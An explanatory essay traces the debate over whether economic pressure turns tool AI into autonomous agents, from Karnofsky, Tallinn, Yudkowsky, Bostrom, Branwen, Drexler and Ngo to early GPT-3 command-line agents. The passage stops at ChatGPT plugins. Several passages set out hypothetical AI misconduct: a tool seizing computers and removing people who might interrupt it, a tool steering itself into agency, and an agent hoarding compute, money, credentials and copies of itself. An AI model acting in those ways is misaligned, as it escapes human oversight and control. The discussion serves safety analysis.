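# Tool AI and agents: the argument that economic pressure would turn one into the other, and what the industry did

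## Tool, oracle and agent: what the words mean

Tool AI is a proposed form of advanced artificial intelligence that works out information or plans, displays them, and leaves every action to a person. An AI agent chooses and carries out actions toward a task, sees the results and continues without a person directing each step. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 and 2012 that tools were a safer way to build very capable machines. Over the following years, several writers replied that tools would not stay tools, because customers would prefer agents as more useful and companies that didn't build them would lose to those that did. Software companies have since built many agents, often on top of chatbots that began by answering questions, so we can now compare the argument with what happened. The comparison depends on a few words that authors use differently,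 especially "agent".

### Karnofsky's proposal

Karnofsky came to the subject while assessing the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a small non-profit that expected advanced AI to pursue goals of its own and worked on making those goals harmless. In May and June 2011 he argued about this by phone and email with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who thought the institute's work important. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. In the published exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Karnofsky repeatedly asks why a computer that can calculate what the world would look like after each of several possible actions shouldn't just report the calculation and let somebody else act.

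His example was Google Maps. The user names a destination, the program returns a route, and the user can add a constraint or pick another road to get a new one. The program does not drive a car unless somebody connects it to one, and Karnofsky thought doing so was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". On 18 May he wrote the idea out as pseudocode, an outline of a program for people to read. Lines starting with # are explanatory additions.

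```
# turn the user's request into a way of scoring outcomes
utility_function = construct_utility_function(process_user_input());

# go through every action on a fixed list
foreach $action in $all_possible_actions {

  # predict what would follow from it
  $action_outcome = prediction_function($action, $data);

  # score that prediction
  $utility = utility_function($action_outcome);

  # remember the best action so far
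  if ($utility > $leading_utility) {
    $leading_utility = $utility; $leading_action = $action; }
}

# display the winner
report($leading_action);
```

"Utility" here is a number for how well an outcome serves the request. Karnofsky thought only prediction_function had to exceed what people and computers could already do. The data and the list of actions were fixed in advance, and report() opened a display similar to Google Maps, where the user could break the winning action into parts and see the predicted consequences of each.

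Now suppose a programmer replaces report() with execute(). This changes one word in the last line and none of the parts that would be hard to write, so the program still makes the same predictions, gives the same scores and picks the same winner. But a mistake in the request now has worse consequences. If the request doesn't mention that the user wants to avoid toll roads, the user of the tool can see the toll road on the map and add the constraint, while the user of the agent finds out only after being driven there.

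Karnofsky drew the same contrast in prose in his May 2012 essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, the relevant part of which is reprinted in the LessWrong post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. (Gwern Branwen misdates the essay to May 2013 in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.) Both a tool and an agent first calculate the action A that would maximize some parameter P on an existing data set D. A tool then summarizes the calculation for the user, including likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that scored well. An agent's second step is "Execute Action A". Karnofsky argued that programmers can choose which second step to attach wherever they can separate the calculation from the rest, and he thought they could do so with practically all existing software. He suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence itself has this structure, listing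 and scoring possible actions before taking any.

Karnofsky's essay also defines a tool as having no motives. Google Maps ranks routes but gains nothing when a driver takes one, so he saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone. A tool takes its data as fixed, but Karnofsky allowed it a predetermined set of safe, simple actions for fetching more. He also allowed programmers to drop particular steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable, at least where the tool was only gathering information. Critics mostly attacked the summarizing step, which Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools versus agents*, considered nearly the entire problem.

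### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted the possibilities differently in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace's reading-group notes on the chapter, *Superintelligence 15* and *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs*, and the discussion under them preserve his four types:

- An oracle does nothing but answer questions. A pocket calculator is an oracle for a very narrow range of them.
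- A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one.
- A sovereign acts autonomously in the world, in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range.
- A tool is a system that its designers did not design to show goal-directed behaviour.

Bostrom called the line between genies and sovereigns a fine one and thought each type could more or less emulate the others. An oracle that can work out which command to type next can do a genie's work if a person types each command.

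Karnofsky defined a tool by what happens to its output, while Bostrom defined it by the absence of a goal, so they would classify some systems differently. Grace imagines a program that continually reads scientific papers and writes accurate, engaging science books without trying to bring about any particular result. It has no goal, so it fits Bostrom's description of a tool. If it also published the books itself, Karnofsky would have to call its second step "execute", and it would not be a tool by his definition.

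Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, defines oracles as systems for safely answering questions. It adds that people often assume they are "boxed", meaning cut off from the world except for their answers. Karnofsky wanted to keep his proposal separate from this idea, since a tool has no motives that anyone would need to contain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, was unpersuaded, and in his *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* he classed Karnofsky's tools as "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". The disagreement matters little for the economic argument, because an oracle and a tool both give an answer and stop.

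### How a language model becomes an agent

Neither Karnofsky nor Bostrom was writing about language models, the technology under most of the agents of the 2020s. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given some text, it produces a continuation, one fragment at a time, and after further training on following instructions, the continuation is usually an answer. The bare model keeps nothing from one use to the next unless somebody supplies the earlier text again. It is therefore a fairly pure case of report(), but it produces its plan as prose, without the list of scored candidate actions that made Karnofsky's program easy to inspect.

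A tool call is a piece of that output in an agreed format, which names a program and supplies its inputs, for instance "open this file" or "run the tests". The model cannot run anything itself, so other software has to recognise the format and start the program. (The vocabulary is unlucky: a model that can call many tools is usually part of an agent, and Tool AI is the name for a system that leaves the acting to people.) The software that does this is the wrapper, which engineers also call a scaffold or harness. It is ordinary code, and its core is short:

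```
text = the task
repeat:
    output = model(text)
    if output contains no tool call: show output and stop
    result = run(the tool call)
    text = text + output + result
```

Adding execute() to the end of Karnofsky's program would produce a system that acts once, on data somebody supplied beforehand, and never detects whether the action worked. The last line of the wrapper adds this feedback by making each result part of the input for the next decision. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this cycle as gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome, and uses it to distinguish an agent from a workflow or a prompt. Tallinn had a similar idea in 2011, when he wrote of adding a "master" program to Karnofsky's predictor.

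A small repair job illustrates the loop. Suppose a program that calculates the number of days in a month is failing a test. A person types "fix the failing test" and leaves. The model first outputs a call to run the tests. The wrapper runs them and adds the result to the text, which shows that the program gave 29 days for February 1900 instead of 28. The model then outputs a call to open the file, which treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. Next it outputs an edit that excludes years divisible by 100, followed by another call to run the tests. February 1900 now passes, but February 2000, which passed before, comes out as 28 days instead of 29. With that result in the text, the model outputs a second edit, which restores years divisible by 400, and another call to run the tests, which all pass. Its last output describes the repair and contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

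The person gave one instruction, and the wrapper called the model seven times and carried out six actions. The first edit created the second bug, and running the changed program revealed it. A chatbot without a wrapper might have produced the right rule at once, but if it had produced the half-right one, the person would have had to paste the code in, run the tests and come back with the new error.

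One more line before run() can add human approval to the same code by showing a person the proposed action and waiting for a yes. The system is then somewhere between a tool and an agent, because the machine chooses each step and a person permits it. Many wrappers require approval only for some actions, such as edits, and let the model open files freely, which is close to the exception Karnofsky made for gathering data.

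A model can run in the loop without having been trained to act, but developers can train it to do so through reinforcement learning. The system makes an attempt, a procedure gives it a numerical score called the reward, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. For the repair job, developers could run the loop on thousands of broken programs and give a reward of one when all tests pass and zero otherwise. Karnofsky thought in 2011 that this worked for chess, where a programmer can simulate the whole environment, but doubted that it could produce general intelligence, which seemed to him to need a perfect simulation of the real world. Software repair is closer to chess than to the real world in this respect, because its environment is a program that developers can copy and rerun.

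Some definitions include the training method. Branwen's "Agent AIs" learn by reinforcement and also act on their own, while his "Tool AIs" only compute, for example by classifying or predicting. In practice, a system can have either of the agent properties without the other. Developers can use reinforcement learning to make a model better at mathematics without giving it any way to act, and they can put a wrapper around a model that has had no such training so that it can act.

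### Four things "agent" can mean

*The AI Agent Index* (2025) says that no definition of "AI agent" is widely accepted, and uses four loose properties instead. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) collects definitions ranging from Cristiano Castelfranchi's in 1995, which described an agent as a system oriented toward a certain state of the world, to company descriptions of software that resolves customers' complaints. Separating four meanings of the term clears up much of the confusion.

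"Agent" can mean a system that acts on the world, so that its output takes effect without a person carrying it out. Such systems are common and need not be intelligent. A script that checks a server and sends an email when the server goes down is an agent in this sense.

"Agent" may also mean a system that acts without approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses "agency" to mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and "autonomy" to mean the extent to which a system's design lets it operate without its user. By these definitions, the test-repairing program has the same agency whether or not it asks before each edit, but it has less autonomy if it asks.

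Another property to consider is how long a system runs. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that long-running services, background programs that act unprompted, and planners that pursue objectives all existed separately in older software. Duration alone is weak evidence of goals, since a web server may run for years. But a long-running system is harder to audit or upgrade, because somebody has to do that while it is working.

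The remaining meaning, having goals that outlast the task, is the hardest to pin down. The repair loop stops when the tests pass, leaving an edited file. A system with lasting goals would still favour some state of affairs after that, or would do the repair to serve a further goal. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) distinguishes "goal persistence", which is adapting when an approach fails, from "preference rigidity", which is holding the same preferences across tasks. The repair program shows goal persistence when it responds to the February 2000 failure, and it can do that without preference rigidity.

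Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. They argue that pursuing such a preference requires a persistent state that tracks it. On their account, a model that only imitates human text has no goals, and developers typically introduce them through instruction training and reinforcement learning from human ratings. A preference for answers that people rate highly still falls short of a goal that persists after the task ends, and how often training produces such a goal is an open question.

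| System | Acts on the world | Acts without approval | Runs for a long time | Goals outlast the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps displaying a route | no | does not act | no | no |
| Script that emails when a server fails | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Test-repairing program that asks before each edit | yes | no | no | no |
| The same program without the question | yes | yes | no | no |
| Bostrom's sovereign | yes | yes | often | often |

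The economic argument is mainly about acting on the world and acting without approval. Branwen argues that people would rather be at their destination than have good directions to it, and that a human who has to check every step slows the machine down. Running for a long time matters only as the jobs get longer, since someone who wants a week's work done without supervision needs a system that can keep going for a week.

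Fears of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of resources and institutions against human wishes, are mainly about systems that run for a long time and have lasting goals. *On the Loose*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, gives the usual argument that a capable agent with a long-horizon objective may find it rational to hold on to computing power, money, credentials and copies of itself, because losing them would frustrate the objective. A program whose objective ends when the tests pass has little use for any of these. The ability to act still matters, because a system with lasting goals and no means of acting could work only through what it told people. Customers have an obvious reason to pay for software that makes a repair without their help or supervision, but it is hard to think of one who would want it to keep pursuing a goal after the repair is done. If commercial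 pressure leads to lasting goals at all, it probably does so indirectly, through longer jobs and training that rewards results.

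## The argument before 2020 and its five claims

The argument that economic pressure would turn tools into agents began in Karnofsky's emails with Tallinn in May 2011. Over the next eight years, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Branwen added more reasons, while a long report from Oxford in 2019 forecast a different outcome. Some parts of the argument concern programming, and others concern what customers want or how rival companies behave, so one part could be wrong even if the others are right.

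### Tallinn's "master" program

On the phone, Tallinn's first worry was that a tool could do harm while calculating, for instance by seizing vast resources to check its answer. Amodei, on the same call, doubted that the institute's concepts would fit the machines people ended up building, but he didn't comment on tools. Tallinn turned to wrappers three days later, after Karnofsky had emailed him a simpler picture. Karnofsky suggested that people might one day understand prediction as well as they understand arithmetic, and write that understanding into a program. The program would then predict far better than any person without ever changing its own code.

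Tallinn thought such a predictor would be unstable even if it had no drive to improve itself. In his published exchange with Karnofsky, he described how someone could connect it, on purpose or through a bug, to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal. His example was a program that keeps asking the predictor which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends them. The master program needs no intelligence, and its author doesn't have to understand how the predictor works.

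Karnofsky answered that he was more afraid of a person using the machine to gain control of the world than of somebody attaching a goal to it. Two days later he said that connecting Google Maps to a car is "neither easy nor tempting", which is one claim about engineering and another about motives. On 25 May Tallinn challenged both. He asked whether Karnofsky agreed that adding a main loop, which he now called the "master function", was "rather trivial". He also asked Karnofsky to imagine several groups running rival systems, each under "enormous strategic pressure" to make its own the most powerful. One way to do so would be to cut the time the system spends waiting for a person.

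Karnofsky replied the next day. He answered the point about the loop with "Probably though not definitely", because a program that could only send data might accomplish less than a well-funded, able-bodied human. He answered the point about competitive pressure with "Yes", but added that it didn't seem very relevant. He expected the first owner of such a machine to have a decisive advantage, since a single day's lead would be enough to start developing superweapons and then stop everyone else's projects. He thought even a greedy owner in that position would have no reason to let the machine loose and good reason to fear doing so.

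Karnofsky granted most of what Tallinn had asked, but his reply assumed that one machine would appear suddenly and far ahead of all others. Its owner would then have time to study each plan before acting on it. The reply doesn't cover the case where several companies have machines of similar quality, and an owner who stops to study each plan may lose customers to one who doesn't.

In June he gave a broader reason for expecting tools. He wrote that nearly all software so far makes predictions and suggestions for a human partner, and that people connect it to something that acts only once they are very confident that this is safe. He expected advanced AI to follow the same pattern because such software is both the most useful and the safest. Tallinn restated the position as three claims: the first general AI would be a tool, its calculations would have no harmful side effects, and nobody would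 use it to build another kind of AI. He put the probability that all three were true below 10%, and probably below 1%. Karnofsky thought the summary was slightly unfair but close enough. He wrote that their remaining disagreement had more to do with "social science-type intuitions" about how people would use such a system than with computer science.

### Yudkowsky's counterexamples

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (June 2012), Yudkowsky gave counterexamples to Karnofsky's claim about existing software. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mixture without anyone's permission. Factory robots move by themselves instead of flashing suggestions at a worker, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that give advice because those are the ones they look at, but such programs make up only a small part of all code.

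Yudkowsky's explanation is that asking a person takes time, which is worthwhile only if the person knows something the program doesn't. He expected human and machine judgement to mix mainly where machines still lacked some skill. In theorem proving, for example, a person might suggest the route to a proof and leave the program to follow it.

His examples are all narrow programs with few possible actions, and engineers test such programs heavily before letting them run. Karnofsky had allowed for this. The examples therefore don't settle whether companies would let a much more general system act before they had good reason to trust it. But they count against Karnofsky's picture of software as a partner that makes suggestions. Engineers remove a question to the user once it is more trouble than it is worth, and hardly anyone objects.

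Yudkowsky's reply also questioned what human approval is worth. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn to avoid losing the game, the full explanation is a search through billions of sequences of moves. An oracle might also propose a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, when nobody can verify that the protein will fold as predicted. A person who approves either suggestion is taking it on faith. Yudkowsky raised this as a safety problem, and he thought that instructing the oracle to give only understandable plans would create new safety problems. It also matters economically, because the better a system becomes, the less a person can add by checking its individual choices, while the checking still takes time. Yudkowsky admitted that he had made little progress on specifying what people gain by approving an AI's suggestions.

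### Two arguments that do not depend on customers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom worried that a tool might become an agent while still working out its answer. In passages that Branwen quotes in his notes to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a programmer gives the software a test for success and leaves it to search for a solution. If the search is sophisticated enough, the software may first plan how to search, including what data to gather and how to use its computing power. It might find that the most promising plan begins with acquiring more computers and getting rid of people who could interrupt it. Bostrom concluded that a tool versatile enough to replace an agent might need a search this powerful. In that case, designers would do better to build an agent openly, because they could more easily see which criteria determine its behavior.

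This danger depends on the software being able to carry out a plan it has found. Karnofsky's program could not, because it could only display its answer, but a program that can run code or rent computers during its search might be able to. Bostrom's more useful observation for the economic argument is that a modern economy has too many tasks, and they change too much, for programmers to write special software for each one. He inferred that software able to learn new tasks on its own would have great advantages. This is a reason to want general systems, whether they are tools or agents.

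Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* has almost the same title as Branwen's essay, but its argument doesn't involve markets. Armstrong imagines asking a tool for the best plan to reach some goal with its owner's resources, which include the tool itself. Since the tool may be the most powerful of these resources, the best plan for almost any goal is likely to include turning it into an agent with that goal. The plan might not do this explicitly, but could instead get people to always consult the tool and follow its advice, which would have much the same result.

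In the economic argument, people convert a tool into an agent because they want to, whereas in Armstrong's the tool proposes the change, even if nobody had thought of it. A commenter objected that a tool told to do something finite and stop won't create an agent that carries on. Armstrong replied that a tool can suggest a plan and then stop as instructed, and the plan can be to make it an agent. He called the argument "somewhat weaker" than a similar one about other kinds of AI, and said it was unclear how far his toy example applied to real systems. Sales of agents can't test his argument, because a company building an agent to meet demand isn't evidence of what a tool would have advised.

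### Branwen on speed and error

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, gave the economic argument its fullest form in his essay, first published in 2016. He kept revising it, so some of the current text is hindsight. For example, he writes that Bostrom's worry about planning inside a tool had seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could imitate agents. The main thesis is older, and in August 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander mentioned in *Book Review* that several people had cited the essay to him. None of the arguments below depends on anything that happened after 2019.

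Branwen's argument about speed uses Amdahl's law, a rule that computer engineers use to work out how much they gain by improving one part of a process. Suppose a fraction *p* of the total time goes on a part that they can make *s* times faster. The rest takes as long as before, so:

```
speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)
```

If engineers make a step that takes 10% of the time instantaneous, the whole process becomes about 11% faster (Branwen rounds this to 10%). Any further speedup has to come from the steps that take the other 90%.

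His example is high-frequency trading, in which firms compete to place orders a tiny fraction of a second before others. Suppose a person who oversees the trading program accounts for half the delay in each decision and the program accounts for the other half, so *p* is 0.5. Making the program ten times faster gives 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times the original speed. Even an infinitely fast program would only double the original speed (1/0.5) as long as the firm keeps the person. The table shows what the firm would gain at each stage by removing the person.

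| Speed of the program | Speed of the whole process with the person | Person's share of the delay | Gain from then removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× (today) | 1.00× | 50% | 2× |
| 2× | 1.33× | 67% | 3× |
| 10× | 1.82× | 91% | 11× |
| 100× | 1.98× | 99% | 101× |

The last column shows why Branwen expected the pressure to grow. The person works at the same speed as before, but each improvement to the program increases the loss from waiting for them. Branwen concluded that a firm might eventually accept an AI that was worse than the person in many other respects if it was cheaper or faster.

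The calculation is sound, but it covers only time and assumes that a person checks every decision. A trading firm profits from tiny differences in speed, but a hospital choosing a treatment usually doesn't. The result also changes a great deal if the person checks less often. If a program works for eight hours and a person then reviews the result for five minutes, the review takes only 5 of the 485 minutes, so faster software could still make the process up to 97 times as fast. Companies can therefore recover most of the lost time by asking for approval of finished work instead of single steps. This protects people as well as step-by-step approval does only if nothing takes effect before the review. After eight hours, a reviewer can still reject a draft but is too late to stop the program from deleting a database.

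A company could also hire more supervisors, which would let it make more decisions in a day but wouldn't make any one decision faster. Branwen also doubted that organisations could hire fast enough. He cited the US Air Force, which had trouble recruiting and keeping enough pilots to oversee its drones, and he saw signs that the remaining oversight was turning into rubber-stamping.

A person can also make the results worse. Branwen's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer assistance. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the play to the programs and won by choosing well among the suggested moves. Around 2007, by Branwen's account, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. By then, the players' own contribution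 was largely preparing opening moves in advance.

Chess favours this argument because everybody agrees on what counts as winning, so the player knows nothing about the goal that the program lacks. In Karnofsky's Google Maps example, only the user knows that toll roads are unwelcome. People who approve plans are sometimes checking the machine's competence and sometimes telling it what they want, and better software makes only the checking unnecessary.

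### Branwen on what buyers want and what agents learn

Besides the argument from speed, Branwen argued that advice is only a substitute for what people want. An investor who could have the profit wouldn't pay for excellent advice on which stock to hold for a few microseconds. He therefore expected buyers to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse". He thought laws, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters might slow this down, but the pressure would remain. The weak point is that Branwen doesn't define "considerably", so anyone defending the prediction against slow sales can always answer that the agents aren't good enough yet.

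Branwen also counted more systems as agents than Karnofsky would have. One example was YouTube, which replaced a program that predicted the next video a viewer would watch with one that used reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. According to Branwen, the lead author of the work said in 2019 that this was the site's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. But the new program still recommended videos, and people still chose whether to watch them, so it remained a tool in the sense used here. Branwen also suspected that Google Maps had become an agent, because Google tests changes on its users and keeps those that increase use of the service.

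The other half of his essay argues that agents would also be more intelligent. It counts as an "action" any choice a program makes about its own work. A neural network can choose which parts of its input to focus on, how long to keep computing, and which examples to learn from. Other programs can choose the network's design. Only the last items on Branwen's list, such as running experiments, involve acting on anything outside the computer.

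A program that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose it has to find the temperature at which a glue fails, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees. If somebody else picks the test temperatures at random, the program needs on the order of a hundred tests to find the point to within about one degree. If it picks them itself, it can test 50, then 25 or 75 depending on the result, and keep halving the range, so it needs only about seven. Branwen cites a general result of this kind for a toy problem, in which the number of examples grows with 1/ε for passive learning and with log(1/ε) for active learning, where ε is the error the user will tolerate.

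Branwen's laboratory example is AlphaGo, a Go program. It first learned to predict moves in recorded human games, which brought it to professional level, and it became superhuman only by playing against itself. Branwen thought that learning only from good human play leaves gaps, because experts avoid the worst mistakes and their games therefore contain few examples of how to respond to them.

Much of this evidence doesn't favour the kind of agent that customers would buy. A chatbot can concentrate on one part of a question, and spend longer on hard questions, while leaving every action to the user. AlphaGo's developers could have had it display the best move with a score and let a person play it, even though it had learned by playing. If learning by acting makes systems more intelligent, companies have a reason to train them that way, but they need another reason, such as customers' preferences,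 to sell the result as an agent.

Branwen's "trivial proof" is meant to show that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. An agent can choose to take no action except to communicate, and it then behaves as a tool. Tools are therefore a subset of agents, and the best member of a set can't be worse than the best member of a subset. Where acting helps, the best agent can do better than the best tool.

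Branwen stated that his proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough horizon for its exploration to pay off. Companies don't always meet these conditions. The proof also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, whereas a company chooses between two systems it has trained on a limited budget. An agent with too little training may carry out a bad decision that a tool would only have suggested. Branwen acknowledged that adding all these choices makes a system harder to build and can take much more computing power to train, and that a reader could accept the proof and still believe that agents and tools come out equally intelligent, since "at least as well" allows for a tie.

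### Drexler's forecast of AI services

The fullest case on the other side came from the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He expected advanced AI to arrive as a growing range of services, each performing a bounded task. A translation program, his standard example, might translate better than any human and use a great deal of knowledge about the world without having any aim beyond translating the text. One service would develop new services, so the collection could eventually cover every task that a general agent could do.

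Drexler's main reason was that buyers value particular results, such as a designed spacecraft or a proved theorem, and no single result requires every ability at once. If somebody needs a new ability, developers can use AI to design, test and improve a new service. A general agent that improves itself would need the same machinery, and putting it all into one system would make that system harder to build and inspect. With separate components, developers can test each one, replace it, and use others to look for its mistakes. Drexler also expected competition to make each component more specialized, because anything it does outside its task wastes resources.

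Drexler agreed with Branwen about trading. In what he called tactical tasks, such as guiding missiles or high-frequency trading, speed is so valuable that competition will favour direct control by AI. Strategic decisions are less urgent, and it is often unclear which outcome would be best. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so leaders can get most of the benefit and still make the choice themselves. In a hurry, they could scan a list of good options and pick one by instinct. They could also approve the system's responses to emergencies in advance, as American nuclear planners have done over decades for attacks that would leave little time to think. Drexler therefore expected senior people to keep their authority unless somebody forced them out.

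Drexler saw approval differently from Yudkowsky. He considered finding out what people want part of the work, so he saw effective oversight as a source of value. In medical research, the law and institutional rules also require oversight. He thought AI could help people oversee other AI by describing a proposal's likely effects on people and highlighting the parts they would care about most.

Drexler didn't predict a world without agents. He included agents with bounded tasks among the services, and he thought that people would probably build general agents eventually, unless somebody actively prevented it, simply because so many wanted to. So the success of, say, a program that repairs software doesn't refute him. It would count against him if one general agent displaced the specialised services, or if leaders routinely handed over their strategic decisions. (He reassessed the forecast himself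 in 2023.)

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed the model with Drexler several times and published his objections as *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He accepted that services could replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anybody built a single superhuman system. But he argued that services powerful enough to compete with a general agent would then be hard to keep safe individually, and that weaker ones would be hard to combine into anything competitive.

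Some tasks don't divide well. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on wide background knowledge, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. He also pointed out that people use the same mental abilities for most of what they do. If many services need similar abilities, it may be cheaper to build one system that has them all and learns new tasks quickly. That system would look much like the general agent that Drexler thought unnecessary.

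Ngo also expected strong pressure to take people out of the process. He wrote that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on the strategy one AI suggests or on the way another AI carries it out. The company might then combine its AI systems into one and give it an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous.

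The example works because shareholder value is a fairly simple goal, so the executive has little to add about what the owners want. Drexler's argument is stronger for a government weighing faster growth against cleaner air, because nobody can calculate the right balance without asking people what they prefer. The two forecasts could both be right, but about different kinds of decisions.

Scott Alexander was undecided after reading Drexler's report. He suspected that if a program that only suggests plans is less effective than an agent, somebody will eventually feel pressure to build the agent, and he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed. He also wondered whether agency could be separated from thinking, since people constantly decide what to look at, whose advice to seek and which part of a problem to try first. He noted that AI had solved very difficult problems up to 2019 without making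 such decisions in an agentic way, and asked whether this could continue forever.

### The five claims and how to test them

In 2023, a post titled *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* asked who had been right. One reply credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing the chatbots, but judged that Branwen was winning because people were turning them into agents as fast as they could. Both judgments may be fair, since the argument contains five claims that can be right or wrong independently.

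| Claim | What it holds | Who argued for it | Who doubted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapping | Turning a capable question-answerer into an agent takes little more than a loop | Tallinn | Karnofsky, slightly |
| Usefulness | Buyers want outcomes rather than advice, so they prefer agents unless these are considerably worse | Branwen | Karnofsky; Drexler, for general agents |
| Approval | As systems improve, the person approving each step becomes the bottleneck, and companies or users remove that person | Tallinn, Yudkowsky, Branwen, Ngo | Drexler, for strategic decisions |
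| Capability | Learning to act also makes a system better at thinking, so pure tools fall behind in intelligence too | Branwen | Drexler, who thought general ability did not require general agents |
| Restraint | A voluntary limit to tools does not last, because whoever drops it gains an advantage | Tallinn, Branwen, Ngo | Karnofsky |

The table puts some of these positions more strongly than their authors did. Tallinn asked about waiting time as one source of competitive pressure but did not say outright that people would disappear from the process. Yudkowsky explained why most software doesn't ask for advice but did not predict when developers would stop asking for it in advanced AI.

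If outsiders with no control over a model's training could turn it into a working agent with a little ordinary code, that would be strong evidence for the wrapping claim. If such agents keep failing until the developer retrains the model to act, the claim is only half right, because wrapping a model in a loop produces a system that acts but not one that people can rely on. Tallinn had no reason to distinguish acting from acting reliably, because he was imagining a predictor that already correctly predicted the result of every action.

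The best evidence on usefulness comes from customers who can choose between advice and action at a similar price and quality. Branwen was right if they choose agents and keep paying for them, and wrong, or at least early, if they try agents and go back to asking questions or use them only for a few kinds of work. Announcements of new agents are weak evidence because they show what companies hope to sell, not what people use.

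Testing the approval claim requires measuring both how often a system asks for approval and how often the person refuses. A system may ask a hundred times a day, but if the person approves every request without reading it, the person has no real control. The claim gains support if people stop checking as systems improve, especially where faster rivals have already stopped. It loses support if people keep real control over actions with serious consequences even when the system is usually right. A shift from checking every step to checking finished work would partly support the claim. It would confirm that step-by-step approval was a bottleneck, but people would still be checking the work.

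A clean test of the capability claim would compare two versions of the same model, only one of which had learned by taking actions and seeing the results, on questions that both had to answer without tools. Branwen's claim would gain support if the version that had acted did clearly better, and would fail if the other did as well. Reinforcement learning on written mathematics problems doesn't settle the matter, because it counts as acting only in Branwen's broad sense.

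Testing the restraint claim requires a developer to accept a limit voluntarily while competitors remain free to ignore it. If the developer loses customers and drops the limit, that supports the claim, and if it keeps the limit for years without much loss, that counts against it. A law that binds every company doesn't test the claim, because nobody gains by being the first to abandon the limit. The claim also depends on two others, that agents are more useful than tools and that they are more intelligent. If both are false, a company gains little by building agents and could easily keep a promise to build only tools.

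## ChatGPT plugins and Auto-GPT: who first turned chatbots into agents, and why

Nobody could test the wrapping claim properly until outsiders could use a capable question-answerer from their own programs. That became possible in June 2020, when OpenAI gave selected developers an API, an interface through which one program uses another, that let them send text to GPT-3 over the internet and receive its continuation. The developers couldn't change how OpenAI had trained GPT-3, but some of them almost immediately tried to give it access to a computer.

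### GPT-3 and the command line

A command line lets a person operate a computer by typing commands such as `pwd`, which displays the name of the current folder. A command line suits a language model, whose only output is text. Within days of the API's opening, people were using GPT-3 to turn plain English into such commands, as in *The Way you Write Code Is About to Change* (Towards Data Science, 18 June 2020). GPT-3 only translated, and a person decided whether to run the result, so it was still a tool in Karnofsky's sense. Within weeks, somebody had apparently connected the API straight to a command line and tried to make the system run by itself.

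Another developer gave GPT-3 control of the Chrome browser and the objective "Please buy me AirPods". The code of a web page was far too long for GPT-3 to process at once, so the developer's program split each page into pieces. GPT-3 proposed an action for each piece, then picked the best proposal in a separate call. The system reached the product page but was then sidetracked by Walmart's privacy policy. Gwern Branwen lists the attempt, without a date, in a bibliography of early GPT-3 experiments.

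George Mandis built a simpler wrapper, described in *Ask a computer! A toy powered by GPT-3 and reckless abandon* (2022), because he wanted to ask his computer questions about itself. His program sends the user's question to OpenAI's model and requests a command that is likely to reveal the answer. It runs whatever comes back without checking it, then sends the output to the model with the original question. If the user asks how much disk space is left, the model might first reply with a command that lists the disks, then with a sentence giving the figure. Mandis called the unchecked step "completely reckless" and told readers not to use the program.

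Mandis's toy runs the wrapper's cycle only once, so the model receives the result of its action but can't act again. If the first command fails, the user gets a poor answer. A programmer could fix that by putting the same steps in a loop. Karnofsky had expected people to connect software to something that acts only when they were very confident that this was safe. Mandis did it while warning that it was unsafe, because it was fun and only his own computer was at risk. A company with customers has more to lose, so the toy is weak evidence of what companies would do, but it shows that some reasonable people find the connection tempting.

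### What plugins let ChatGPT do

OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023, four months after launching the chatbot. In *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the company explained the need for them much as Tallinn had explained his master function. It wrote that "the only thing language models can do out-of-the-box is emit text", and that another process has to carry out any instructions in the text.

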